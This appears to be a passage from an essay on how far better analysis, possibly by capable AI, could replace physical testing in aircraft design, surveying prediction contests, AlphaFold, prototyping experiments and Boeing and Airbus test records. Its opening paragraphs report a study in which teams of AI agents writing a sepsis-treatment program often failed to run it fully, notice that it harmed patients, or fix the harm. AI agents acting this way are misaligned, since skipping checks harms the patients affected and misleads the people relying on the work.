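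Copies can also fail to check things they are able to notice. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same software tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise. The team's manager split the work into eight modules and gave one to each of the eight coders.

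With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two weakest. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, discover that it harmed patients, or try to fix the harm once they found it. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

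Having the agents review one another's modules did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy, which is close to Brooks's advice, was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any module, and to have the manager write a safety specification first.

The same model did better alone, so the trouble came from dividing the work and not from a shared blind spot. The study is only indirect evidence about aircraft, because it measured how agents traded safety against cost and not whether they made engineering errors. The results also differed on a second task, a news recommender, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and the three behaviours explained the gaps less well. All five models were Anthropic's.

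An aircraft design thus involves more knowledge than a human mind can hold, but a capable AI could largely overcome that limit, ideally with one agent responsible for the whole design. Unwritten knowledge is mostly a problem of missing facts, so however much an AI can remember, it still needs either records of what experienced engineers saw or new tests that reveal the same things. Uncaught mistakes also stem from the limits of minds, but extra memory and extra copies of an AI don't solve this problem, because the design needs a check that doesn't rely on the designer's assumptions. A physical test can provide that check if the choice of what to test doesn't rely on those assumptions too.

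## Controlled tests of prediction and prototyping

Experiments can show how much today's designers can work out without a test. In a blind prediction contest, organisers run a physical test, keep the result secret and ask expert teams to calculate it. Because the result is secret, the teams can't adjust their models to fit it. Other researchers have compared people who design something using prototypes with people who must design it without them.

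### A wind turbine in a NASA tunnel

In 2000 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory put a wind turbine with a 10-metre rotor into the world's largest wind tunnel, at NASA's Ames centre in California. Outdoor wind is never steady, so it is hard to tell whether a bad prediction comes from the model or the weather. In the tunnel, the air speed typically stayed within 0.1 metres per second of its target, and pressure readings taken a week apart were nearly identical.

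Before releasing any data, the laboratory invited specialists to predict the turbine's behaviour in 20 conditions. Thirty experts from 18 organisations took part, using 19 modelling programs. All received the same detailed description of the turbine, including wind tunnel tests of its blade section. Simms, Schreck and colleagues (2001) note in *NREL Unsteady Aerodynamics Experiment in the NASA-Ames Wind Tunnel* that this description gave modellers much more information than they would have about an unbuilt turbine.

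The easiest condition in the comparison by Simms and colleagues was a gentle wind from straight ahead, with no part of the blade stalled. Even there, predicted power ranged from 25% to 175% of the measured value, and the predicted force bending the blades ranged from 85% to 150%. In stronger winds, with much of the blade stalled, predicted power ranged from 30% to 275%.

The participants thought their errors in the easy condition came mainly from differences in how they used the blade data. The data came from tests of a fixed blade section in a straight flow. Each modeller had to choose among several sets of measurements, then correct them for the blade's rotation and the flow around its tip. A better designer could presumably have avoided many of these errors without a new test. Some modellers also got the total right by luck, because they predicted too much force on one part of the blade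 and too little on another. A blade built to carry the loads they predicted would have been inadequate, even though their figure for power would have been fine.

With the wind straight ahead, one CFD program consistently gave by far the best predictions of the forces along the blade, even in deep stall. The description of the turbine therefore contained enough information to predict the forces well in those conditions, and the other teams lacked a good enough method. But the program needed days of computer time for each case and could not handle wind from an angle. Its user also warned that it had given poor results for some other blade shapes. A designer with all the predictions but no tunnel data would have had little reason to choose this program's.

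### Airliners in cruise

Since 2001 the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) has run workshops in which teams calculate the drag of a model airliner and compare their answers with wind tunnel data. The organisers choose models whose measurements are public, so the tests are not blind. Disagreement among the teams is therefore stronger evidence about how well they can predict drag than agreement is.

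The first workshop used a wing and fuselage without engines or a tail, at 75% of the speed of sound. Wind tunnel tests measured about 286 counts of drag, where one count is a drag coefficient of 0.0001. *Summary of Data from the First AIAA CFD Drag Prediction Workshop* (Levy, Zickuhr and colleagues, 2002) reports that 18 participants submitted 35 predictions from 14 programs. The average prediction was 304 counts, but individual predictions ranged from 226 (21% too low) to 500 (74% too high).

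Levy and colleagues called this range "quite unacceptable", but found that five outliers accounted for much of it and that some of those came from users' mistakes. They traced most of the error in the average to a known simplification, which was that the teams treated the boundary layer as turbulent everywhere. Part of it was smooth on the real model, which lowered the measured drag by an estimated 13 counts. Allowing for this leaves an error of about 4 counts, or 1.5%.

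By the seventh workshop, in 2022, the drag predictions generally agreed well with the wind tunnel measurements. Tinoco and Keye's *Drag Predictions at and beyond Cruise for the Common Research Model* summarises 33 sets of results from 18 teams. The teams did worse at predicting pitching moment, the tendency of the air to push the nose up or down, when the wing was at a steep angle. This matters for safety because a sudden change in pitching moment can make an aircraft hard to control.

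Tinoco and Keye then shifted every team's results to match the tunnel at a single value of lift. The predictions became essentially identical to one another from there until shock waves began to separate the air from the wing. One measurement can therefore calibrate calculations for similar conditions, which is good evidence that better calculation reduces the number of tests. But the range was short, from a lift coefficient of 0.53 to about 0.57, and beyond it the predictions spread apart again.

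A few entries matched the wind tunnel data very well even at steep angles, and Tinoco and Keye say they don't know why. Luck may be part of the reason. If each of 33 entries had a 5% chance of matching by accident, the chance of at least one match would be about 82%.

The teams also had a lot of practice. All seven workshops used one of three basic aircraft shapes, and Tinoco and Keye remark that engineers have spent decades working out how to arrange the grid for simple shapes like these. The good drag predictions therefore show how well people can calculate drag for a familiar kind of aircraft after years of comparing their answers with measurements, but they are much weaker evidence of how well people could do this for a new kind.

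The measurements are imperfect too. The teams in 2001 calculated the flow around an aircraft in open air, but the tunnel had walls and a support holding the model. Morrison, Kleb and Vassberg, reviewing a decade of the workshops, warn that because of such simplifications the calculations shouldn't necessarily match the tunnel result, and that the average of the calculations isn't necessarily closer to the truth. The eighth workshop was scheduled for June 2026, and AIAA set up a working group for it called "Source of Scatter". The organisers planned to present the main findings at a conference in 2027 (Chwalowski, 2026, *AePW-4 High-Angle Working Group Meeting*).

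### Airliners near the stall

An airliner coming in to land extends slats at the front of its wings and flaps at the back, which let it fly slowly without stalling. If the wing's maximum lift is 10% lower than the designers expected, its stalling speed is about 5% higher. Participants in a separate series of AIAA workshops have tried to predict maximum lift since 2010. The series grew from 21 participants with 39 sets of results to 44 participants with 184 sets in 2022.

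*High-Lift Prediction Workshops* (Rumsey, 2024) reviews the first four rounds and concludes that the usual averaged-flow CFD method can't reliably predict lift near the stall. Some teams using it came close to the measured lift, but typically because their calculations had too much air separating from the outer wing and too little near the root, and the two errors roughly cancelled. A designer who trusted such a calculation might be badly wrong after changing the wing's shape.

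Some of the disagreement came from programming errors. In 2017 the organisers asked teams to run a simple case with a known answer, to check that their programs implemented the turbulence formula correctly, and only 6 of 19 programs clearly passed. In a similar check in 2022, all but two of the submissions were acceptable, but the programs that passed still disagreed about the complete aircraft.

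The fifth workshop, in August 2024, compared the averaged-flow method with two kinds of calculation that follow the large swirls individually. One is the large-eddy simulation described earlier, which uses a formula at the surface. The other is a hybrid that uses the averaged-flow method close to the surface. The scatter figures below are for an aircraft ready to land and come from the High Lift Prediction Workshop's *Committee Summary* (2024). They are in units of lift coefficient and equal about 3.5 standard deviations of the teams' predictions.

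| Method | Scatter at a low angle | Scatter near maximum lift |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged flow | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Hybrid | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Large-eddy simulation with a formula at the surface | 0.17 | 0.19 |

This aircraft's maximum lift coefficient is roughly 2.5, so the averaged-flow predictions were spread over nearly a fifth of that value. The newer methods did much better near the stall but worse at the low angle. The organisers expect two wind tunnels to agree within about 0.01. They wrote that scatter always appears when teams use different programs and methods, and that "it's not going away over time".

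More computing power alone did not fix this. One large-eddy simulation on a very fine grid appeared to settle on a maximum lift that was too low. A simulation on a coarser grid came closer to the measurement because it treated the air flowing over the slats as smooth instead of turbulent. This improvement required a better understanding of the flow, which is a point in favour of intelligence, but the teams investigated the flow because their predictions kept falling short of the measured lift. The organisers still doubt that the correction can predict the result for a new aircraft.

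In 2022, five teams simulated the wind tunnel along with the model, and all of them matched the measured lift very well. At least some of the error in the other entries may therefore have come from comparing a simulated aircraft in open air with a real model in a tunnel. But Rumsey thinks the one averaged-flow entry among the five probably still had the wrong flow pattern.

### Tearing metal

Predicting when a metal part will tear is difficult because the metal stretches a long way before it breaks, and the break starts in a small region where the stretching concentrates. Sandia National Laboratories, a US research centre that works mainly on nuclear weapons, has run blind contests on this problem, starting with its own staff. Boyce, Foulk and colleagues describe a test in which four teams made blind predictions with methods that Sandia was developing.

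Thirteen teams entered the first public contest, using anything from simple hand calculations to simulations of the metal at several scales. According to *The Sandia Fracture Challenge*, some methods did better than others, but the results showed "a striking lack of consistency across research groups".

Fourteen teams took part in the second contest, in 2014. They predicted how a sheet of titanium alloy would tear when a machine pulled it slowly or quickly, including the path of the crack, the peak force and how far the sheet would stretch before cracking. Three laboratories measured the results independently. Boyce et al. list several weaknesses in the predictions. Teams differed in how they modelled the machine's grip on the sheet, and the fast test required them to account for the heat the metal produces as it deforms. They also had trouble setting the constants in their models from the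 limited data available.

These weaknesses have different remedies. A careful designer could model the grips correctly from a drawing and work out that fast stretching heats the metal. But if the available tests don't determine a constant, the designer has to run another test or allow for a range of values.

The third contest used a 3D-printed stainless steel bar with holes and internal cavities. The organisers supplied much more data than before, including pull tests on samples printed alongside the bars and X-ray scans of the bars. The 21 teams generally did better than teams in the earlier contests. *The Third Sandia Fracture Challenge* attributes this to more mature models and lessons from those contests, and the extra data probably helped too. The bar may also have been easier to predict than it looked. All the bars failed in the same way because the holes concentrated stress so strongly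 that small printing flaws hardly mattered.

Every Sandia team started with measurements of the material and had to predict how a more complicated part would behave. An aircraft engineer who has tested coupons and wants to skip the component test is in a similar position. The contests suggest that skipping that test would have been risky with the methods of the time, though less so when the coupons were plentiful and came from the same batch as the part.

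### Protein shapes and the value of old measurements

Protein scientists have run a blind contest called CASP every two years since 1994. Teams predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences before laboratories publish the measured shapes. Judges score each prediction from 0 to 100 by how much of the predicted protein chain lies close to its measured position. A prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

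On the hardest proteins, those that don't resemble any known structure, the best team scored about 40 in 2016. Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold program reached nearly 60 in 2018. AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on the hardest proteins in 2020, and its median score across all proteins was 92.

DeepMind said it had trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 measured structures and large databases of protein sequences whose structures nobody had measured. The sequences contain indirect evidence about shape. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together from one species to another, they probably touch in the folded protein. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reported that accuracy dropped substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences.

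Protein structure prediction is the best evidence that old experiments can replace new ones. In 2022 DeepMind published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, over 1,000 for each measured structure in the training data. Not all of them are accurate, but many biologists can now start from a prediction instead of spending months on a measurement. At a common estimate of about $100,000 each, the 170,000 measured structures would have cost $17 billion.

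CASP also supports Yudkowsky's claim that people waste the data they have. The public database already held about 125,000 protein structures at the end of 2016. It grew by less than 40% over the next four years, while the best score on the hardest proteins more than doubled. Most of the improvement must have come from better methods and more computing, because most of the data was already available. Someone looking only at the scores up to 2016 might have concluded that the problem needed many more measurements. The lack of progress in predicting maximum lift could be misleading in the same way, because a contest measures how well current tools and their users predict, and a better mind might get much more out of the same information.

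But protein scientists had advantages that aircraft designers lack. Nearly all natural proteins consist of the same 20 building blocks, so patterns found in one protein often recur in others. Biologists also measured the same thing for each protein and put the results in one public database. Aircraft manufacturers have tested far fewer designs, measured different things on each and kept most of the results private. Machine-learned turbulence formulas are as unreliable outside their training data as other machine-learned simulators. Rumsey doubts that they will soon improve predictions for a wing with its flaps down.

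Laboratories have measured far fewer structures of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, than of proteins. When the CASP contest added RNA in 2022, the machine-learning programs had less data to learn from, and they did worse than teams that relied more on expert knowledge and older methods. An AI that designs aircraft might face a similar shortage of data, at least until manufacturers share their test records or someone takes many more measurements.

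### Designing with and without prototypes

In a prediction contest, people analyse a design that already exists, so the results can't show how much a prototype helps someone create one. Steven Dow and colleagues at Stanford University tested this directly in *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints* (2009). They gave 28 people the same amount of time to build a container from everyday materials that would protect a raw egg from a fall. Half had plenty of eggs and were told to keep testing their designs as they went. The others had a single egg, so they could not risk a test that might break it.

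The researchers then dropped each container from increasing heights until the egg broke. The containers of people who had run tests survived falls of about 1.9 metres on average, compared with about 1 metre for the others. People who had done an egg-drop exercise before also did better. Newcomers who could test did about as well as experienced people who couldn't, so earlier tests seem to have been a fair substitute for new ones, much as old measurements were for AlphaFold. This comparison is only suggestive, though, because it divides 28 people into four small groups.

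Because the researchers chose who could test, the experiment is fairly good evidence that testing caused the improvement. It is much weaker evidence about expert engineers, because none of the participants could calculate how a bundle of foam and straws would crumple. A designer who could might have gained little from the extra eggs. Each test also took only a few seconds and at worst broke an egg.

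Dow and other colleagues next tested whether designers do better when they make several prototypes before getting comments, in *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (2010). Thirty-three people, mostly novices, each made five prototypes and a final version of a web advertisement for a magazine. All received the same amount of criticism. Some got comments after every prototype. The others made three prototypes before getting comments on them, then made two more before getting comments on those. When the researchers ran the final advertisements online, the second group's attracted more clicks per viewing. The second group's advertisements also varied more, and experts rated them higher.

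A follow-up, *Prototyping Dynamics* (2011), put 84 people into pairs. Pairs who showed each other several designs produced better advertisements than pairs who shared only one, even when those pairs had made several. Comparing alternatives apparently taught people more than refining a single idea. Together the two studies suggest that a designer can learn more from the same number of prototypes by choosing them well. But an advertisement is designed to please people and has no hidden physical behavior, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to machines.

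### When a prototype is cheap

Stefan Thomke of Harvard Business School studied several hundred projects in which professional engineers designed electronic circuits. Some teams used custom chips, which a factory had to make, so each new version took weeks and cost a lot. Others used programmable chips, which engineers could reconfigure at their desks in minutes.

In *Managing Experimentation in the Design of New Products* (1998), Thomke treats simulation and prototyping as two ways to find the same mistakes. Simulation finds the obvious ones quickly, but each further mistake takes longer to find. An engineer should therefore switch to a prototype once it would find the next mistake faster. Suppose simulation would take three days to find the next mistake. The engineer should switch if trying the circuit in a programmable chip takes an hour, but keep simulating if the prototype is a custom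 chip that takes eight weeks to make.

The teams behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Those with programmable chips simulated less and built many more prototypes. Thomke reported in an earlier paper on the same research, *The Role of Flexibility in the Development of New Products* (1997), that projects with custom chips took 2.2 times as many person-months as those with programmable chips. He attributed about a quarter of the difference to how teams handled the risk of design changes. Teams with programmable chips could accept that risk and correct mistakes later, instead of trying to prevent them all.

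The engineers in Thomke's study chose their own chips, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised experiment. They tended to use custom chips for larger circuits and for products expected to sell in large numbers, and statistical adjustments may not have removed all the effects of that choice. Programmable chips also saved work unrelated to prototyping, such as preparing for manufacture. The factor of 2.2 therefore does not measure the benefit of prototyping alone.

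The teams with programmable chips built more prototypes, but that does not mean they were worse designers, so prototype counts alone are not a good measure of design skill. A more intelligent designer would find mistakes faster on paper and so would switch to hardware later, but cheaper prototypes would lead the same designer to switch earlier. An AI that lowered the cost of both analysis and manufacturing might run more tests than people do now, even if it could have managed with fewer.

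## What aircraft programmes show

Aircraft makers can calculate far more than they could when the first gliders flew, so their records can show whether better understanding has reduced testing. Boeing now tests far fewer wing shapes in wind tunnels than it did around 1980, but it still loads complete airframes to their limits and flies new airliners for at least as many hours as before.

### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

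The Wright brothers designed their gliders of 1900 and 1901 from published data, and neither flew as well as they expected. By their own measurements, the 1901 glider produced a third of the lift they had calculated, according to NASA. They had used the standard formula

lift = k × S × V² × C

where S is the area of the wing, V is the speed of the air, and C depends on the wing's shape and angle. They took C from tables by Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer. The number k, known as Smeaton's coefficient, represents the pressure of moving air, and the accepted value was 0.005. A glider with too little lift shows that something in the calculation is wrong, but not whether it is k or C.

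Results from their kites and gliders made the brothers suspect that the accepted value of k was wrong. To check C, they built a small wind tunnel in late 1901. Its balance compared the lift of a model wing with the force of the same wind on small flat plates, so k and the exact wind speed cancelled out. According to the National Park Service, they tested more than 200 surfaces in about two months. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission notes that they were surprised to find Lilienthal's tables of C largely correct. The error was in k, whose true value is about 0.0033.

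That error explains only part of the missing lift. It alone would have left the glider with two thirds of the predicted lift (0.0033/0.005), but the glider produced only one third. Most of the remaining shortfall probably arose because the brothers had applied Lilienthal's figures to wings with different proportions and a different curve. More reading might have exposed the mistake in k, since the American scientist Samuel Langley was already using a value close to their 0.0033. But hardly anyone had compared curved wings of different proportions, so somebody had to measure them.

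The tunnel let the brothers test wings without building a glider for each one and taking it from Ohio to the North Carolina coast. Their 1902 glider, designed from the tunnel data, produced about as much lift as they expected. But it sometimes slid sideways out of a turn and hit the sand. The tunnel could not have revealed this problem, because it measured only lift and drag in steady flow. They discovered it by flying the glider, and fixed it by making the tail movable.

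### Fewer wings in the tunnel

At Boeing, CFD has taken over much of the work of comparing wings. Tinoco (2009), in *Validation and Minimizing CFD Uncertainty for Commercial Aircraft Applications*, counts the wings that Boeing tested in wind tunnels while settling the outer shape of its airliners. The count fell from 77 at the start of the 1980s, when Boeing was developing the 767, to 38, 18 and then 11. It was 11 again by about 2005, when Boeing was designing the 787. Doug Ball, a chief engineer at Boeing, also gave 77 for the 767, but only seven for recent models such as the 787, in the Council on Competitiveness' *Boeing Catches a Lift with High Performance Computing* (2009). The two counts may have been made differently, but both fell by at least 85%.

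Boeing's engineers designed wings by "cut and try" until the 1980s, when they could no longer meet their drag targets that way. They switched to inverse design, in which an engineer specifies the pressures that the air should exert on the wing and a program calculates a shape to produce them. When that also fell short in the 1990s, on a four-engined airliner, they turned to programs that search for the shape with the least drag. By 2009 they were running one of their computational fluid dynamics programs on tens of thousands of cases a year, so they were examining many more wings than before and building models of only the most promising. The wings also improved. The 777's wing was 21% thicker than the wings of the 757 and 767, which saves weight, yet the 777 was faster.

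Tinoco and Ball both put the reduction in total tunnel testing at about half, a smaller drop than in the number of wings tested. If their figures cover the same period, each wing that reached the tunnel got roughly four to five times as much testing as before. Calculation mostly replaced the tests for choosing between wings, and engineers still measured the chosen wing thoroughly. The direct savings were modest by the standards of an airliner programme. A 2003 Boeing presentation, published by NITRD, the US government's computing research programme, puts the cost at $150,000 per test configuration. With one configuration per wing, going from 77 wings to 11 would save about $10 million.

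Tinoco also shows why choosing between wings is the easier task. Boeing's engineers added one fixed correction to all their calculated drag figures and relied on the differences between shapes. A program that overestimates the drag of two wings by the same amount still ranks them correctly. In one of Tinoco's comparisons, most of the calculations were done before the tunnel test, and they tracked the measurements well. A designer can therefore pick the better wing without a test, but may still need one before promising an airline a particular fuel consumption.

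Engineers can also waste effort by trusting a measurement too much. Tinoco describes a CFD team that spent nearly a year trying to match the measured position of a shock wave on a wing. The shock had appeared in different places in three rounds of wind tunnel tests, because at that condition a tiny change in speed or angle moved it a long way. Checking this sensitivity first would have shown that a close match was unlikely, and could have saved most of the year.

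As in the AIAA workshops, calculation is weaker where air separates from the wing. In early flight tests, the F/A-18E/F fighter sometimes rolled without the pilot's command when manoeuvring near the speed of sound. Anderson (2012) attributes this to air separating unevenly from the tops of the two wings, and describes a later Boeing study of whether CFD could predict the underlying loss of lift. Engineers found the cure, a porous cover over the joint where each wing folds, largely by trying modifications in flight.

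### The mockup that disappeared and the flights that didn't

Boeing almost eliminated one kind of prototype, the full-size mockup, when it developed the 777. It had built mockups of earlier airliners to check that pipes, brackets and wires fitted together, because clashing parts were a major cause of changes in the factory. For the 777, engineers looked for clashes in a shared computer model. Boeing built a mockup of the nose to check the model, and cancelled the others when the parts fitted. *The Boeing 777* (Glende, 1997) reports 60% to 90% fewer changes and fitting problems than on the 767. Wolf Glende was the programme's chief engineer for systems, so he had reason to present it favourably, but Boeing used the method again on later aircraft.

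A computer can replace a mockup because the drawings already contain the necessary facts. If two pipes pass through the same space, their dimensions show it. People needed mockups mainly because they could not keep track of so many dimensions, a limit that more intelligence or memory would remove.

On the same programme, Boeing expanded other tests. Airlines had complained that they were finishing the development of new aircraft in service, and they wanted the 777 to work from the first day. Boeing therefore ran equipment until it failed to identify weak points, and connected the electronics in a laboratory with real generators and wiring. It ran engines through 3,000 cycles on the ground. It also simulated 1,000 airline flights to show that the aircraft was reliable enough for ETOPS, the rules under which twin-engined airliners may fly far from the nearest airport. Earlier models had needed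 two years of service to get that permission.

Two aircraft of a later version, the 777-300ER, made only 38 ETOPS flights in 2003. Experience with the type probably contributed more to this reduction than calculation did. Aviation Week's *Ortberg Says ETOPS Testing Will Not Delay 777-9 Delivery Timing* (2026) forecasts a similar campaign for the 777-9.

The total amount of flight testing has not fallen. Aviation Week's *Certification Tests Continue* gives the total for the original 777, and FlightGlobal gives the total for the 787. Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) gives the figures for the three newest aircraft.

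| Aircraft | Flight test hours | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| 777 | Over 3,000 | Certified, April 1995 |
| 787 | 4,645 | Certified, August 2011 |
| 777-9 | Over 4,800 | Half of certification testing done, July 2026 |
| 737-10 | About 2,060 | 98% of certification flying done, July 2026 |
| 737-7 | 686 | Certification flying finished, July 2026 |

Before the 787 flew, Boeing planned about 3,100 hours of flight tests and 3,700 hours of ground tests, FlightGlobal reported. The aircraft needed 50% more flight testing than planned. The 777-9 is legally a new version of the 777, but its flight testing had already lasted much longer than the original's had when it was certified.

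These totals are a poor measure of how much engineers did not know. The original 777's figure covers only its first certification, and nine test aircraft eventually flew 6,700 hours, according to AirlineRatings' *How are airliners flight tested?*. Manufacturers also fly many tests twice, once for themselves and once for the regulator. AirInsight reports that only about 107 hours of the 777-9's flying had counted towards certification when a fault stopped the flights in 2024, more than four years after the aircraft first flew. Better prediction would mainly reduce the company's own test flights.

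### Loading the structure until it breaks

When engineers load a complete airframe, they check a calculation already based on thousands of smaller tests. In February 2006 the wing of an A380 test airframe broke between 1.45 and 1.5 times limit load, just short of the required 1.5. In FlightGlobal's *Airbus A380 test wing breaks just below ultimate load target*, Airbus's engineering chief, Alain Garcia, said that breaking within 3% of the target showed how accurate the computer model was. Garcia had an interest in saying so, but he also gave a good reason why such a small error mattered. Airbus had been trying to save weight, and its calculations showed no margin at ultimate load.

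The 777 wing did slightly better in 1995. Boeing showed that it could withstand 150% of limit load, then kept increasing the load until the wing broke at about 154%. The A380 wing broke up to 3% below the required load, and the 777 wing about 3% above it. The difference between passing and failing was smaller than the error one could reasonably expect in the calculation.

If predictions of a wing's strength have a typical error (standard deviation) of 3% of the required load, a wing designed to break at that load has an even chance of failing the test. If the designer aims 10% higher and errors follow a bell curve, the wing will fail less than once in 1,000 times. A manufacturer willing to carry the extra weight could therefore be fairly confident in the wing without testing it, provided that the structure contains no error of a kind that the 3% figure leaves out.

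The 787 had such an error. *A Composite Commercial Jet Takes Wing* (Talbot, 2010) describes a demonstration wing box, the main load-carrying part of the wing, that Boeing had prepared for testing in 2006. Boeing (2008) reported testing another to destruction. Then, in a test of the full airframe in spring 2009, layers of composite began to separate where the wing joins the fuselage, at well below ultimate load. Boeing's model had underestimated the stress in these small areas. The company called off the first flight days before it was due, reinforced the joint and flew in December. Boeing (2010) announced that the strengthened airframe had reached ultimate load, with the wings bent up by about 7.6 metres, and that the initial results were positive.

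A better analyst might have modelled the joint in finer detail and found the high stress. The designers knew the shape and the materials, so the error seems to have come more from their method than from missing information. But a large composite airliner wing was new, and nobody had a record of where models of such wings tend to be wrong.

The 777X, the family that includes the 777-9, fell just short of the target load in its final structural test, as the A380 had. In September 2019 the fuselage of a test airframe tore open behind the wing at about 99% of that load, while engineers were bending the wings with the cabin under pressure. Aerospace Testing International's *Boeing 777X testing program history* lists the fuselage, the GE9X engine and new manufacturing processes among the early setbacks.

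Other faults appeared only after long use. In August 2024 Boeing found a broken thrust link, a part that transfers the engine's push to the airframe, on a 777-9 test aircraft that had been flying for years. Boeing and the engine's maker redesigned the part, and flights resumed in early 2025, according to AeroXplorer's *When Will the Boeing 777X Enter Service?*. In January 2026 a durability problem emerged with a seal in the GE9X engine. A single test to ultimate load could not have revealed either fault. To predict them, a designer would need to know the vibration, heat and wear on the parts in service, which is hard to establish before the engine has run on the wing.

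### When regulators accept a calculation

After the A380 wing broke, Airbus did not test another. FlightGlobal reported that the co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company said it had enough evidence to prove the wing was good, perhaps with minor reinforcement. Airbus corrected its model with data from the broken wing, then used it to show that production wings, which had a slightly different structure, would be strong enough. It added about 30 kilograms of reinforcement. Regulators certified the aircraft that December, accepting a calculation in place of a second test, but the first test had already shown how large the model's error was.

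Engineers already establish most of an airliner's strength by calculation. Boeing's engineers considered six or seven combinations of loads for the 707 in the 1950s, according to Ball, and by 2009 they were simulating thousands. A test rig can apply only a few of them. Engineers fit the airframe with strain gauges, which measure how much the metal or composite stretches, and compare the readings with the model's predictions. If the two agree for the loads tested, the engineers rely on the model for the rest. Mark Jenks, who led development of the 787, said in Smithsonian Magazine's *Then & Now Under Stress* that certification was based on "analysis supported by test".

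Manufacturers would like to do the same for flight tests. *Development Strategies for Uncertainty Quantification to Enable Aircraft Certification by Analysis*, published by NASA, sets the standard that, for each requirement, the calculation must be accurate enough to give the same level of safety as a flight test. US rules on flight performance and handling already permit calculations, but only if they are based on test results and equally accurate. Aerospace America gives the example of a manufacturer that might have to show that the aircraft stays stable with one engine out at a particular speed, height and angle of bank.

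A calculation with a known error can still be useful if the designer leaves enough margin. Twin-engined airliners must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 2.4% after an engine fails on take-off. Suppose a calculation gives 2.6%, with a possible error of 0.3 percentage points either way. The true figure could be 2.3%, so the manufacturer has not shown compliance. It could run a flight test, which might reduce the error to 0.1 points and show whether the aircraft complies. Alternatively, it could lower the aircraft's permitted weight until the calculated gradient reaches 2.7%. For a 250-tonne airliner with typical drag, that means carrying about 2.3 tonnes less, the weight of more than 20 passengers with their luggage. Over the life of a fleet, that lost capacity would cost much more than the flight test.

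In 2021 the AIAA issued recommendations on using flight models to reduce the flying needed for certification. GlobalSpec's *When Flight Modelling Is Used to Reduce Flight Testing Supporting Aircraft Certification* (2021) describes them as addressing "future potential applications". By 2026 such use was still limited, and manufacturers had to justify it separately for each requirement. As with flight loads, their case is strongest when a new version differs only slightly from an aircraft with plenty of flight data.

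### The T-7A and other digitally designed aircraft

In recent years some manufacturers have promised that "digital design", in which everyone works from one detailed computer model of the aircraft, will shorten development. The best-known example is the T-7A, a two-seat jet trainer that Boeing developed with Saab for the US Air Force. Boeing says it took 36 months to get from a firm concept to the first flight, in December 2016, and that digital methods cut assembly hours by 80% and halved software development time. Even so, the company started by building and flying two prototypes.

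The later record is much worse. *Advanced Pilot Trainer* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for Congress, found that the Air Force had not resolved serious problems with the escape system, flight software, simulator and maintenance arrangements. The report criticised the new schedule for relying on "favorable outcomes not supported by past performance", as quoted in Defense One's *Tardy Training Jet Reveals Limits of Digital Design, Air Force Says* (2023).

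The T-7's escape system had trouble ejecting smaller pilots safely, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO: Boeing Unlikely to Meet Revised T-7 Schedule*. Engineers test the system by using rockets to push a cockpit along a track, then ejecting a seat with a dummy in it. The programme planned seven more tests at three-month intervals, with no time to repeat a failed test. But Breaking Defense's *Boeing backs T-7 amid stinging GAO report* (2023) noted that the last two tests had been 15 months apart. At that rate, seven tests would take almost nine years.

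The fiscal 2025 report from the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, recorded a plan to begin realistic trials with Air Force crews in fiscal 2027. The GAO's July 2026 assessment was more pessimistic. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that the Air Force had approved the start of T-7A production in April, but that most developmental testing would not finish until April 2028, more than 11 years after the first flight. MiGFlug's *T-7A Full-Rate Production Slips to 2029* (2026) reports that the decision on full-rate production slipped by two years, to January 2029, and that auditors blamed extra engineering analysis, a shortage of flyable aircraft and slow software.

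The T-7A is reasonable evidence that digital design speeds up the work of making parts fit, as it did on the 777. It also suggests that a design method shouldn't be judged by the date of the first flight. A shared model of the aircraft's geometry contains little information about how a light pilot's neck will move in a fast airstream. But programmers could in principle find most software faults by thinking, so a much better designer might have avoided much of the software delay.

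The Pentagon began buying production F-35 fighters before it had done much flight testing. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then its acting head of procurement, said that planners had wrongly expected their models to be good enough for flight tests to find few problems. In 2010 a main bulkhead in the version that lands vertically had cracked in a ground fatigue test after about 1,500 simulated flight hours, less than a fifth of its intended life. Correcting such faults meant modifying finished aircraft.

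Northrop Grumman also used digital methods to design the B-21 bomber, which first flew in November 2023. The Air Force has praised its progress but keeps most test results secret. Nobody outside the programme can compare predictions with measurements, so the B-21 is not yet useful evidence for either side.

### Faults in the design and faults in the programme

An aircraft can be late for reasons other than errors in predicting how it would perform. The 787 first flew about 28 months later than Boeing originally planned, and repairing the joint between wing and fuselage took less than six of those months. Much of the remaining delay came from suppliers delivering unfinished sections and from a shortage of fasteners. Poor coordination also caused the A380's wiring problems. When Boeing postponed the 777X to 2027 and took a $4.9 billion charge, it blamed the FAA's slow approval of test flights,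 not new technical faults, according to AVweb's *Boeing Pushes 777X to 2027, Takes $4.9 Billion Charge*.

Such delays are weak evidence about whether a better mind could predict how an aircraft behaves. A superintelligence that also managed the suppliers might avoid many of them, but so might a well-run company. The delays still make design faults more expensive, because engineers discover them later. For example, engineers can't test a T-7A for faults in flight while it waits for spare parts.

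A correct design does not prevent manufacturing faults. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight after workers at Boeing had failed to refit four bolts that hold it in place.

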